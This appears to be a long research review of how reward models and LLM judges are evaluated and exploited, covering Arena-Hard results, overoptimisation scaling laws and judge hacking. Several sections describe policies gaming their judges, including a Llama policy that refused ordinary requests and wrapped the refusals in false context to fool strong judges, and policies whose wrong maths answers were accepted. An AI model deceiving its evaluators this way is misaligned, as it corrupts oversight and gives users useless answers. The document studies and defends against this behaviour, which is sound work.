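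Such prompts separate models well. When the team applied the same procedure to WildChat, the resulting model ranking had a correlation of 0.915 with human rankings, compared with 0.455 for 250 random WildChat prompts. But the benchmark leaves out most everyday requests, so it is weak evidence of how well models handle them.

### Two subsets with two baselines

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) reports that the hard subset of version 2.0 consists of 253 coding prompts and 247 maths prompts. Many of these presumably have a right answer, although the benchmark still relies on a judge to compare responses. A gain on "hard prompts" is therefore a gain on coding and maths, not on difficult advice or essays.

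Scores on the two subsets aren't comparable, because the policy is measured against o3-mini on hard prompts and against Gemini 2.0 Flash on creative writing. On the official leaderboard, as Liu and colleagues reproduce it, Google's Gemma 3 27B scores 12.0% on hard prompts and 68.8% on creative writing, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 27.4% and 47.2%. Gemma is behind Claude on hard prompts and ahead of it on creative writing, but the gap between Gemma's two scores depends on the opponents as well as Gemma's abilities.

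The evaluating judge may widen such gaps. *RLBFF* (2025) notes that the seven models GPT-4.1 rated highest on this benchmark all came from OpenAI, and attributes this to a bias towards the judge's own developer. This bias would lower a Qwen policy's score against o3-mini, also an OpenAI model, but not against Gemini. It should matter less when two Qwen policies are compared with the same baseline.

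### RLLM's results on both subsets

Whitehouse and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to test the policies from their open-ended RLLM runs. In the table, "judge" means an untrained Qwen3 model, the same size as the policy, that compared rollouts in pairs. The ranges are the paper's confidence intervals.

| Policy | Source of the reward | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, thinking | None | 6.4 (5.8–7.1) | 6.9 (5.9–8.0) |
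| | Athene | 4.3 (3.7–5.0) | 15.8 (13.8–17.7) |
| | Skywork-V2 | 6.0 (5.4–6.6) | 8.4 (7.5–9.4) |
| | Judge | 8.5 (7.7–9.3) | 14.7 (13.3–16.5) |
| 1.7B, non-thinking | None | 3.1 (2.5–3.5) | 3.1 (2.2–3.8) |
| | Athene | 3.9 (3.3–4.6) | 8.0 (6.6–9.3) |
| | Skywork-V2 | 3.6 (2.8–4.2) | 7.8 (6.6–9.0) |
| | Judge | 6.0 (5.2–6.7) | 9.1 (7.9–10.3) |
| 8B, thinking | None | 22.4 (20.9–24.1) | 33.3 (30.8–36.0) |
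| | Athene | 25.4 (23.8–27.0) | 57.9 (55.1–59.9) |
| | Skywork-V2 | 26.4 (24.8–28.1) | 50.9 (48.0–53.8) |
| | Judge | 32.7 (31.1–34.2) | 61.9 (59.6–64.2) |

In thinking mode, training the small policy with Athene raised its creative-writing score from 6.9 to 15.8 but lowered its hard-prompt score from 6.4 to 4.3. However, training the 8B policy with Athene raised its hard-prompt score by three points.

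The judge's advantage over the two scalar reward models is more consistent on hard prompts than on creative writing. On hard prompts, the judge beat the better of the two by 2.5, 2.1 and 6.3 points in the three settings, and the intervals never overlap. On creative writing, it was 1.1 points behind Athene in the first setting and 1.1 and 4.0 points ahead in the other two, and the intervals overlap in all three.

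This doesn't mean that the judge improved hard prompts more than creative writing. The 8B policy gained 10.3 points on hard prompts and 28.6 on creative writing. Odds give a rough way to compare these gains despite the different baselines. In the Bradley–Terry model, a policy with rating r beats a baseline with rating b with odds of e^(r − b). Dividing the odds after training by the odds before it cancels b:

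[ p₁ / (1 − p₁) ] / [ p₀ / (1 − p₀) ] = e^(r₁ − r₀)

Here p₀ and p₁ are the win rates before and after training. For the 8B policy trained with the judge, the ratio is 1.7 on hard prompts and 3.3 on creative writing. For the small policy in thinking mode, the ratios are 1.4 and 2.3, respectively. Creative writing therefore improved more in both cases, to the extent that the Bradley–Terry model describes GPT-4.1's verdicts.

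### Comparing more answers at once

Whitehouse and colleagues also varied how the judge scored the small policy's rollouts in thinking mode. The starting scores were 6.4 and 6.9. The number of calls is for eight rollouts and assumes the judge saw each triplet in one order.

| Scoring format | Judge calls | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 8 | 5.3 (4.6–6.1) | 12.4 (10.8–13.8) |
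| Pairs with a random pivot | 14 | 6.3 (5.5–7.1) | 13.9 (12.6–15.1) |
| Every pair | 56 | 8.5 (7.7–9.3) | 14.7 (13.3–16.5) |
| Every triplet | 56 | 10.1 (9.2–11.1) | 13.1 (11.7–14.9) |

On creative writing, the scoring format that used the least compute gained 5.5 points, compared with 7.8 for exhaustive pairwise scoring. On hard prompts, whether training helped at all depended on the format. Scoring one answer at a time left the policy slightly worse than before training, as did the two scalar reward models. The judge wrote out its reasoning in every format, so written reasoning alone didn't produce the gain on hard prompts.

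Meta's summary attributes the pattern to the number of judgements. That can't be the whole explanation if pairs and triplets both took 56 calls. With triplets, each rollout receives 21 scores instead of 14, but the judge also sees an extra competing answer in each call. To separate these effects, the team could have the judge score each answer alone 14 times and average the results.

In Motwani and colleagues' rubric experiments, by contrast, pairwise comparison helped much more with stories than with medical answers. The rubric may explain the difference, because a judge with a list of medical points to look for has less need for a second answer. RLLM's judge had no list, and a small model given one faulty program may detect the fault only when another program behaves differently, though nobody has tested this explanation.

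### What a gain of two points can support

The judge raised the small policy's hard-prompt score from 6.4 to 8.5. On 500 prompts, that is about ten more wins, and the policy still loses to o3-mini more than nine times in ten.

The reported intervals probably make this gain look more certain than it is. Arena-Hard's method resamples verdicts, which makes the intervals too narrow because it treats two verdicts on the same pair of answers as separate evidence. If each prompt were a plain win or loss, a score of 8.5% would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of up to 1.7 points. The gain of 2.1 points is only modestly larger than that. Partial wins and using the same prompts for both policies reduce the error somewhat.

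The evaluating judge's verdicts also vary from run to run. Yorke had GPT-4.1 judge the same answers to the hard prompts three times, with the same instructions and at temperature zero. Between any two runs, an average of 21.2% of prompts changed between a win, a tie and a loss, but most of these changes cancelled out, and the overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. The changes were concentrated on close calls, affecting 43% of tied prompts but only about 5% of those with the clearest winners. RLLM's small policy loses often, so its score should be steadier than those of the evenly matched models in Yorke's test.

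Variation between training runs could be larger. The intervals in the table don't include it because each score comes from a single run. Xu and colleagues' results also showed signs of this variation.

A gain of two to four points in one setting is therefore weak evidence. The evidence for RLLM is stronger, because the judge came first on hard prompts in all three settings. The 8B result is the most convincing, with a lead of 6.3 points and a standard error of at most 2.9. But even a large gain need not mean better answers. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an 8-billion-parameter policy scored 86.2 on hard prompts by deceiving the judge grading its answers.

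### Rewriting the training prompts

*QUBRIC*, a June 2026 paper from Amazon and Georgia Tech, also reports results on both subsets. It argues that vague prompts lead to vague rubrics, so it rewrites the training prompts before writing the rubrics.

One original prompt asked how to do "machine learning trading". Stronger models answered it, and a language model extracted the key points from their answers, such as the need to keep future information out of a test on past data. The language model then wrote a scenario that depends on one of these points. In the new version, a trader's model is 95% accurate on past prices but loses money in live trading, and the policy has to find the flaw. The new prompt has a definite core answer to include in a rubric.

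Narrowing prompts without key points often failed. In one case, a question about safe testosterone levels became a request for a figure from a particular medical guideline. All four sampled answers met none of the six rubric criteria, so GRPO would have had no training signal. With key points, the same question became a scenario about an athlete's test results, and 10 of 13 criteria distinguished between the answers. The team also kept only prompts whose criteria the starting policy met 20–50% of the time.

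They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 8,000 rewritten prompts, with a much larger Qwen3 model as the judge.

| Training | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.0 | 51.6 |
| Skywork-V2 with a length penalty | 71.4 | 42.3 |
| Rewards from rules that check explicit constraints | 63.8 | 42.5 |
| Rubrics, original prompts | 68.6 | 51.2 |
| Rubrics, prompts reworded but not narrowed | 67.1 | 51.6 |
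| Rubrics, scenarios without key points | 73.6 | 57.4 |
| QUBRIC | 76.5 | 58.9 |

(The starting model's 71.0 is far above the 38.2 that the newer Qwen3-32B gets on the official leaderboard, so these scores aren't comparable with RLLM's.)

Rubrics helped only when QUBRIC also narrowed the prompts. Rubric training on the original prompts lowered the hard-prompt score by 2.4 points, while the full method raised it by 5.5 points and raised the creative-writing score by 7.3. The odds ratio is about 1.3 on both subsets, so the method helps both about equally.

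The size of the gain depends on the judge. When the team later switched to Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the gain was 2.6 points on hard prompts, from 68.6 to 71.2, and 5.1 points on creative writing, from 34.4 to 39.5. With the same judge, a different policy, GLM-4.5-Air, gained 4.8 points on hard prompts and 11.4 on creative writing. The improvement looks fairly secure, but 5.5 points is probably a high estimate for hard prompts.

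### Errors that reasoning can catch

One explanation for the judge's lead on hard prompts is that code and maths contain definite errors, which a reasoning judge can find by working through an answer.

RLLM's maths runs test this indirectly, because they are scored with answer keys instead of a judge. Training the small policy with Athene lowered its average on five maths competitions from 35.2 to 29.8. Skywork-V2 raised it to 36.0, and the untrained 1.7-billion-parameter judge raised it to 38.8. The three rewards rank in the same order on Arena-Hard's hard prompts, where Athene also lowered the small policy's score. But the policies in the maths runs were trained on maths problems instead of WildChat prompts. The two results also differ for the 8B policy, since Athene lowered its maths average from 57.7 to 55.0 but raised its hard-prompt score.

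Yorke's experiment is relevant to the judge's role in this explanation. In one version, GPT-4.1 gave only a verdict, without first reasoning, looking for errors or writing its own answer. The share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. Reasoning, or something else in the longer instructions, evidently leads the judge to distinguish between more answers. Yorke had checkable answers for only four prompts, so it is unknown whether the judge distinguishes them correctly.

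A checkable reward isn't enough to ensure gains on hard prompts. In the QUBRIC comparison, rule-based rewards raised the score on a test of following explicit instructions from 84.0 to 89.4 but lowered the hard-prompt score by 7.2 points. Rules that count words or check for a required format don't test whether a program works.

Whitehouse and colleagues did not run the code that each RLLM policy wrote for the hard prompts or check its maths answers, which would have been the direct test.

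### Style and the judge's taste

Another explanation is that creative-writing scores respond more to style than hard-prompt scores do. A reward model that has learned what pleases readers could raise creative-writing scores without making the policy better at solving problems. Athene's effect on the small policy in thinking mode fits this explanation well.

The change of judge in the QUBRIC experiments is stronger evidence, because it involved no training. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the starting model's creative-writing score was 17.2 points lower than the original score, but its hard-prompt score was only 2.4 points lower. Creative-writing scores therefore seem to depend much more on the judge. The difference could be a matter of style, but judges may also disagree about plot or originality.

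Skywork-V2 raised creative-writing scores in all three RLLM settings but lowered them by 9.3 points in the QUBRIC comparison, which used a length penalty. Without the penalty, answers grew so long that many exceeded the benchmark's limits, and scores fell to 25.8 on hard prompts and 21.4 on creative writing. Scalar reward models evidently do not reliably improve creative writing.

Scoring the same creative answers with and without style control would test the explanation more directly, but Whitehouse and colleagues report only one Arena-Hard score per policy and subset.

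### Prompts the judge cannot solve

Capability bias may also affect the results on hard prompts, since a small judge can't solve many of them. In a test on maths and physics problems, RLLM's untrained 1.7-billion-parameter judge assessed only 56.6% of answers correctly, where guessing would give about 50%. Showing it the correct answer raised its accuracy to 70.6%.

Yet this judge improved the small policy on both maths and hard prompts, possibly because its verdicts were averaged. If a judge is right 56.6% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of 15 verdicts is right about 70% of the time. Real errors are not independent, so the true benefit is smaller. Averaging would also explain why extra comparisons helped a lot on hard prompts but little on creative writing, if the judge's individual verdicts on stories were more reliable, but no one has measured whether they were.

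If judge ability were the main limit, a larger judge should lead scalar reward models by more on hard prompts. The 8B judge led by 6.3 points and the smaller judge by 2.5, but the odds ratios are about 1.4 and 1.5, so there is no sign that the lead grows with judge size. The policy's size changed along with the judge's, so even this comparison is unclear.

QUBRIC kept the policy fixed and changed the training judge. The hard-prompt score was 71.9 with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, 71.2 with a 235-billion-parameter one and 70.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Creative-writing scores were also close, between 37.6 and 39.5. The judges didn't have to solve the problems, because the rubrics contained the required content. For example, checking whether an answer mentions that future data leaked into a trader's test takes much less skill than finding the leak.

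## Simulations with a known true judge

RLLM's gains on hard prompts are based on GPT-4.1's verdicts, and nobody knows how often those verdicts are right. Human readers could check them, but checking a policy throughout a thousand training steps would take too much time. A simulation avoids this problem by treating a strong model's verdicts as the truth. Weaker scorers learn from the strong model's labels, a policy trains on the weaker scorers' rewards, and the strong model scores the policy during training. If the rewards keep rising while the strong model's scores fall, the policy is probably exploiting the weaker scorers' errors.

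### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They kept InstructGPT's setup but replaced the human labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and used them to optimise a 1.2-billion-parameter policy.

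They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n leaves the policy's weights alone, but the answers it keeps are no longer typical of the policy. Their KL divergence from the policy's usual answers is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

so choosing from 16 answers gives a divergence of 1.84, and choosing from 1,000 gives 5.91.

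### The curves

Gao and colleagues set the gold score to zero at the start and wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence. These curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early improvement, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. Both depend on the optimisation method, and they can vary with the proxy's size and training data. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives these gold scores:

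| Answers sampled | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here. Past that point, sampling more answers finds ones with higher proxy scores but lower gold scores. Halving β would double both the distance to the peak and its height. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

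The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000. It still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000, so it predicted results beyond the data used to choose it.

Reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it, so a KL of 10 reflects different amounts of optimization in the two methods. At equal proxy scores, their gold scores are much more similar, and reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak.

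### Why the true score falls

Random error in the proxy explains part of the shortfall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both have the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, only 1 point better in truth, because selecting for high scores also selects for lucky noise. In general, the true share of the gain is

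Var(true score) / (Var(true score) + Var(noise))

But under this model the true score still rises whenever the proxy score does, so this kind of noise can make progress disappointing but can't make the policy worse.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy reward model was trained on. Suppose people compared lists of five to ten career ideas and usually preferred the longer one. A reward model could learn that more ideas are better, which is roughly right within that range. If the policy then writes lists of sixty, the reward model scores them highly despite having no data on such lists. This explanation fits the curves, but the team argued for it without testing it separately.

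They also described a worse possibility, in which the policy actively manipulates its scorer. They did not expect this from 2022 models, but warned that their curves might no longer fit once it happened.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the policy could be optimized further before its gold score fell. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

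Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It only made the policy stop changing sooner, as ending the run early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They found no clean formula for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. In their model, the true gain can be no larger than

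σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the standard deviation of the true scores. If p is 0.01, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the data's part of this ceiling by only 14%. It also raises the useful KL budget by about 2.3. Movement beyond that budget risks exploiting the proxy without a matching gain.

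Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with up to 300,000 comparisons. A curve of this form explained 97–99% of the variation in performance. Because of the logarithm, buying more labels is unlikely to solve the problem. But these experiments selected from or reweighted a fixed set of answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy can produce new kinds of answer as it trains.

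### Judges that reason and judges that don't

Liu and colleagues repeated Gao's design with language models as judges. GPT-OSS-120B was the gold judge, scoring answers from 0 to 9. The team trained Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these scores, then used these judges to reward three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, during training of up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

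The answer-only judges had 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters and learned to output a score directly. Every policy learned to exploit its judge. Most eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while the gold judge's scores fell sharply. With a larger training judge, the gold judge's scores generally peaked higher and fell later, much as in Gao's experiments. The team also tried four strengths of KL penalty with the 14-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy, and none prevented the exploitation.

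Answer-only scoring can still work. Human readers liked the summaries from a policy trained on PaLM 2's direct scores, and a developer can stop training before quality starts to fall.

The reasoning judges first learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning as well as its scores, and then trained further with GRPO. Policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with very high scores from both the training judge and the gold judge. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policies' gold-judge scores still fell, though less than with an answer-only judge of the same size.

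The gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. Such a jump suggests that the policies had found a trick, and reading their answers confirmed this for at least one of them. Without these signs, the scores would have indicated a striking success for reasoning judges.

### A high score for a useless answer

The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge learned to refuse ordinary requests and surround the refusal with false context that made it look correct to a judge. Liu and colleagues inspected over 100 of its outputs and found the same strategy throughout. They had already told the judges to look for manipulative text, because policies in early trials had produced it. They then rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target this strategy specifically, but the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, still failed to detect it.

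GPT-4.1 also rewarded the strategy on Arena-Hard v2.0, which used a different judge, different prompts and a different scoring format. The table includes a second Llama policy, which was trained with a pairwise 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge and learned a related form of deception. Each cell gives the style-controlled score, then the raw score.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
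| Llama-3.1-8B, pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6 / 85.6 | 39.1 / 34.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 / 99.2 | 86.2 / 97.2 |
| o3 | 92.4 / 89.3 | 86.8 / 80.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.2 / 63.6 | 38.2 / 37.7 |

By these scores, a small model from 2024 writes about as well as o3. Style control lowered the pairwise policy's hard-prompt score by 11 points, but the policy still matched o3 because the adjustment covers only length and formatting. The pairwise policy probably did better on hard prompts because it had learned to make a competing answer look bad, and Arena-Hard also compares answers in pairs.

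Gao and colleagues' worst case therefore occurred in a policy with only 8 billion parameters. GRPO reinforces any output that scores above its group's average, so a few misleading outputs that happened to score well would have been enough to start the process, without any planning by the policy.

The evidence is strongest for Llama. The policies trained from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 scored lower on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 are also both from OpenAI, and the team tested no judges from other developers on Arena-Hard. Even so, a high score on this benchmark is weak evidence of quality unless someone has read the answers. RLLM's gains are smaller, but it is unclear from the scores alone whether a milder version of the same effect contributed to them.

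### Changing how the training judge learns

Liu and colleagues built the training judge in different ways. Agreement with the gold judge is Krippendorff's alpha times 100, so 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement | Policies according to the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 14B | 87.8 | Exploited the training judge |
| Answer-only, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | Exploited the training judge |
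| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | Very high scores |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | Very high scores |
| Reasoning, 4B, without the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Exploited the training judge |
| Reasoning, 8B, without the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Exploited the training judge |
| Reasoning, 8B, low effort | 79.9 | Worse than with medium effort |
| Reasoning, 8B, medium effort | 86.0 | Worse, on average, than with high effort |

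The gold judge itself wrote a rubric for each prompt. The rubrics raised the agreement of an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge from 41.7 to 60.9. After training, they added only two points and did not stop the policies from exploiting the judge.

Two of the reasoning judges learned from the gold judge's scores by reinforcement learning alone, without seeing its reasoning. For the 4-billion-parameter judge, this reduced agreement by less than one point but completely changed the outcome. To test the effect of reasoning effort, the team trained judges on shorter reasoning from GPT-OSS-120B. Low-effort judges wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning before each score, medium-effort judges 200, and the original high-effort judge 982. More reasoning led to higher gold scores.

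The result was the same with pairwise judges. The answer-only judge agreed with the gold judge on 90.0% of pairs and the reasoning judge on 94.8%, but only training with the reasoning judge produced a policy that the gold judge rated highly.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the gold judge's reasoning matters because it gives the training judge more detailed supervision. Another possible explanation is that a judge that copies the gold judge's reasoning also copies its flaws. A policy that exploits those flaws gets undeservedly high scores from both judges, so its gold score rises. If the policy is instead trained with a different kind of judge, it exploits flaws that the gold judge doesn't share, and its gold score falls. The Llama policy's refusals fit this second explanation better, but both could be partly true. To separate the two, people would have to rate answers from several of these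 policies at several points in training.

Liu and colleagues also tested an untrained Qwen3-4B as a pointwise reasoning judge. Its own scores for the policies rose quickly, but the gold judge's scores showed only limited improvement. This result is relevant to RLLM, which also used an untrained Qwen3 model as its judge for open-ended prompts. RLLM's pointwise judge was less effective than its exhaustive pairwise one, so an untrained pairwise judge might do better in this simulation too, but Liu and colleagues didn't report a policy trained with one.

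### How far and how fast a policy exploits its judge

A gold judge that rewards useless answers is a poor standard of truth, and maths problems offer a better one. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained small policies on school maths problems, with a judge that saw each solution but not the correct answer. A hidden answer key showed which solutions were right.

In one pairing, a 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 57% of a 0.5-billion-parameter policy's answers to new problems before training and 91% afterwards. The policy's accuracy meanwhile fell from 33% to 25%. The accepted errors were fluent and looked like ordinary mistakes. In another pairing, a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's solution that was correct until the last step, where the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

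None of the 12 pairings of policy and judge produced a clear gain in accuracy. When Wang used the answer key instead of a judge to reward the larger, 1.5-billion-parameter policy, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judge was the reason that policy had not improved. The smaller policy made no clear gain even with the answer key.

Wang measured exploitation by the fooled fraction, which is the increase in the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, divided by the largest increase possible. If the share rises from 20% to 60%, it has risen 40 points out of a possible 80, so the fooled fraction is 0.5. The table shows results for the smaller policy. The AUC is the probability that the judge, before training, scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

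| Judge | AUC | Steps until fooled fraction reached 0.3 | Fooled fraction at steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 14 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 17 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 49 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.84 | 23 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.83 | 17 | 0.85 |

Within a family, the policy exploited larger judges less deeply. Across families, a judge's size predicted exploitation poorly, and its initial accuracy predicted it better. The rank correlation between initial AUC and the later fooled fraction was −0.69 over all 12 pairings, with a wide 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14.

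Another possible explanation is that the gap in ability between judge and policy determines how quickly the policy exploits the judge. Two comparisons that Wang chose in advance point against this. In one, the pairing with the larger gap reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations, and in 11 of them the judge was at least as large as the policy. All these judges were answer-only and untrained.

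### Which flaw a policy finds first

Judges often have several known flaws. Some will accept a single punctuation mark as a correct answer, or a bare claim to have solved the problem. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of these a policy would exploit first. A flaw can earn reward only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it, so they multiplied the two rates:

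exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the flaw × share of those the judge accepts

The runs sampled 256 answers per step. Suppose one kind of bad answer makes up 4% of the policy's output and the judge accepts it 30% of the time, so its exposure is about 3.1 rewarded answers per step. Suppose another kind makes up only 0.5% of the output but the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so its exposure is about 1.2. The first kind should take over sooner, even though the judge is much easier to fool with the second.

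The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on maths problems in 36 main runs with seven judges. In 12 runs the policy learned to exploit a flaw, and each time the first flaw it learned to exploit was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted that flaw in six of the 12 runs, and the policy's own tendency did so in two.

The untouched policy produced these flaws in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the team planted them in the fine-tuning data. A flaw had typically been rewarded several hundred times before it dominated the policy's answers, which would take on the order of 10,000 steps at the natural rate. The prediction is convincing for planted flaws but less certain for flaws that arise without planting.

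Exposure may still explain why exploitation took longer in some other experiments than in others. Wang's policies made fluent mistakes from the start, and the judges accepted many of them, so exploitation took only a few dozen steps. The deception that Liu and colleagues found was presumably very rare at first and took hundreds of steps.

All the exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' main runs happened on hard prompts. Judges initially accepted about a fifth of answers to those prompts, so a trick that the judge accepted scored well above its group's average and got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy prompts, judges accepted nearly two-thirds of answers, and the same trick got only 0.7 to 0.8. Training on prompts that the policy rarely gets right therefore makes a judge's mistakes more influential.

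When the team made the judge reject the flaw that had taken over a run, a different flaw took over only 10 or 20 steps later than the first had.

*SimHack* (2026) predicts when exploitation will begin, using a dataset of 325 runs on programming tasks. Its predictions were more accurate than those from five real runs with the same settings. Changing training based on these predictions increased the time before exploitation began by 96.6%. Sampling more rollouts per prompt made exploitation begin earlier, as one would expect if a policy finds flaws by chance.

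### Using several scorers

If scorers make independent errors, averaging them reduces the noise that a policy can exploit. In the earlier example, the true scores and the noise had equal variance, and half the apparent gain was real. Averaging four scorers with independent noise would raise that share to 80%. If half of the noise variance is common to all scorers, averaging four raises it only to 62%, and adding more scorers cannot raise it above 67%.

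*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of real reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because their members made similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from pretraining onwards than when they differed only in fine-tuning. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble whose members share a bias converges on the policy favored by that bias.

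Adding a judge from another family helps with some errors. Wang showed a Llama judge wrong answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge, and it accepted them only slightly more often than usual. Wrong answers that had fooled the larger Qwen judges were more likely to fool the Llama judge too. The best judges may therefore share the errors that are hardest to remove.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example from safety training. People identified ten harmful answers that a commercial safety judge had passed with high confidence. The other language-model judges, including some frontier models, each flagged at most one of the ten.

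### Other defences

Developers can train judges to resist known tricks. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that adding suitable examples to a judge's training data makes it more robust to superficial answers. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, a specialised checker with only 0.5 billion parameters accepted almost none of the planted flaws, and no policy exploited it. However, that checker compares each answer with a known solution, which tasks like career advice don't have.

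The form of the reward also matters. Lee and colleagues rewarded a policy with the judge's estimated probability that an answer was safe. According to a second judge, the amount of harmful text that the first judge confidently passed fell in all 11 runs. When they rounded the same probability to a plain yes or no, the amount rose in both runs. This is probably because rounding gives an answer that barely passes the same full reward as a clearly safe one, so the policy has no incentive to make passing answers safer.

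Debate uses a second model to help the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one player proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and the judge decides. The critic can point out an error that the judge would have missed. The paper reports less reward hacking with this training. According to Wang, the paper also found that policies exploit a frozen judge faster when the judge is weaker.

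Gao and colleagues considered retraining the reward model as the policy changes. If developers do this in k equal stages, with new labels each time, their formula predicts that the gold score will be higher by β · d · log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage, which they did not test. But retraining addresses the cause of the decline, since each new reward model learns from the kinds of answer that the policy now writes.

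### What a gold judge leaves out

Gao and colleagues point out that their simulation captures the difference between a reward model and its labels, but not the difference between the labels and what people want. Labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they asked. In the simulation, the gold model's preference is correct by definition, so this kind of error can't occur.

The gold model also ranks a given pair the same way every time, whereas InstructGPT's labellers disagreed with one another on about a quarter of their pairs. Aouad and colleagues found that their formula still held when they added random noise to the labels, but human disagreement isn't all random. Some readers want blunt career advice and others want encouragement, and a single gold score can't represent both preferences.

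The gold and training models may also resemble each other more than either resembles a person. *Rubric Dropout* measures hacking by how much the gap grows between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another family, so a constant bias in either judge cancels out. But this measure would not have detected a problem with Liu and colleagues' Llama policy, because both judges' scores rose together.

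A fall in the gold score is therefore better evidence that answers got worse than a rise is that they improved. If a stronger judge gives low scores to answers that a weaker one scores highly, the weaker one is usually wrong, but if both give high scores, the answers may be good or the judges may share a flaw. Wang's and Lyu's experiments remove this doubt with answer keys, but only for tasks where the right answer can be defined without a judge. For essays and advice, someone still has to read the outputs. Reading a few of the Llama policy's refusals would have been enough to notice the problem that two strong judges missed.

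## Does a more accurate judge train a better model?

Testing judges in a simulation with a gold judge or an answer key takes a full training run for each one. Developers usually use a method that takes less compute: they measure how often each judge agrees with existing labels on a set of answers, and expect the most accurate judge to train the best policy. Several teams have checked this and found that a judge's accuracy only loosely predicts how good the policy will be.

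### Testing a judge on fixed answers

A typical test item is a prompt with two answers, one of them labelled better. The judge's accuracy is the share of pairs on which it prefers the answer labelled better, so guessing gives about 50%. RewardBench and RM-Bench use such pairs, and JudgeBench does the same for language models acting as judges. RM-Bench also penalises judges that are misled by an attractive style, which changes the ranking. In results collected by Chen and colleagues, a 27-billion-parameter scalar reward model had the highest score on RewardBench, 93.8, but scored only 67.3 on RM-Bench. Their own 8-billion-parameter judge scored 87.2 on RewardBench and 75.7 on RM-Bench.

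*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by putting one right answer among three wrong ones, which lowers the expected score from guessing to 25%. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts came from real users and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks.

| Domain | What is wrong with the wrong answers | How the team set the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | They contain false statements | Two language models had to agree |
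| Precise instructions | They break a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program checked the rule |
| Maths | The result is wrong | Majority vote, then a check by hand |
| Safety | They comply where a refusal was right | Rubrics and human annotation |
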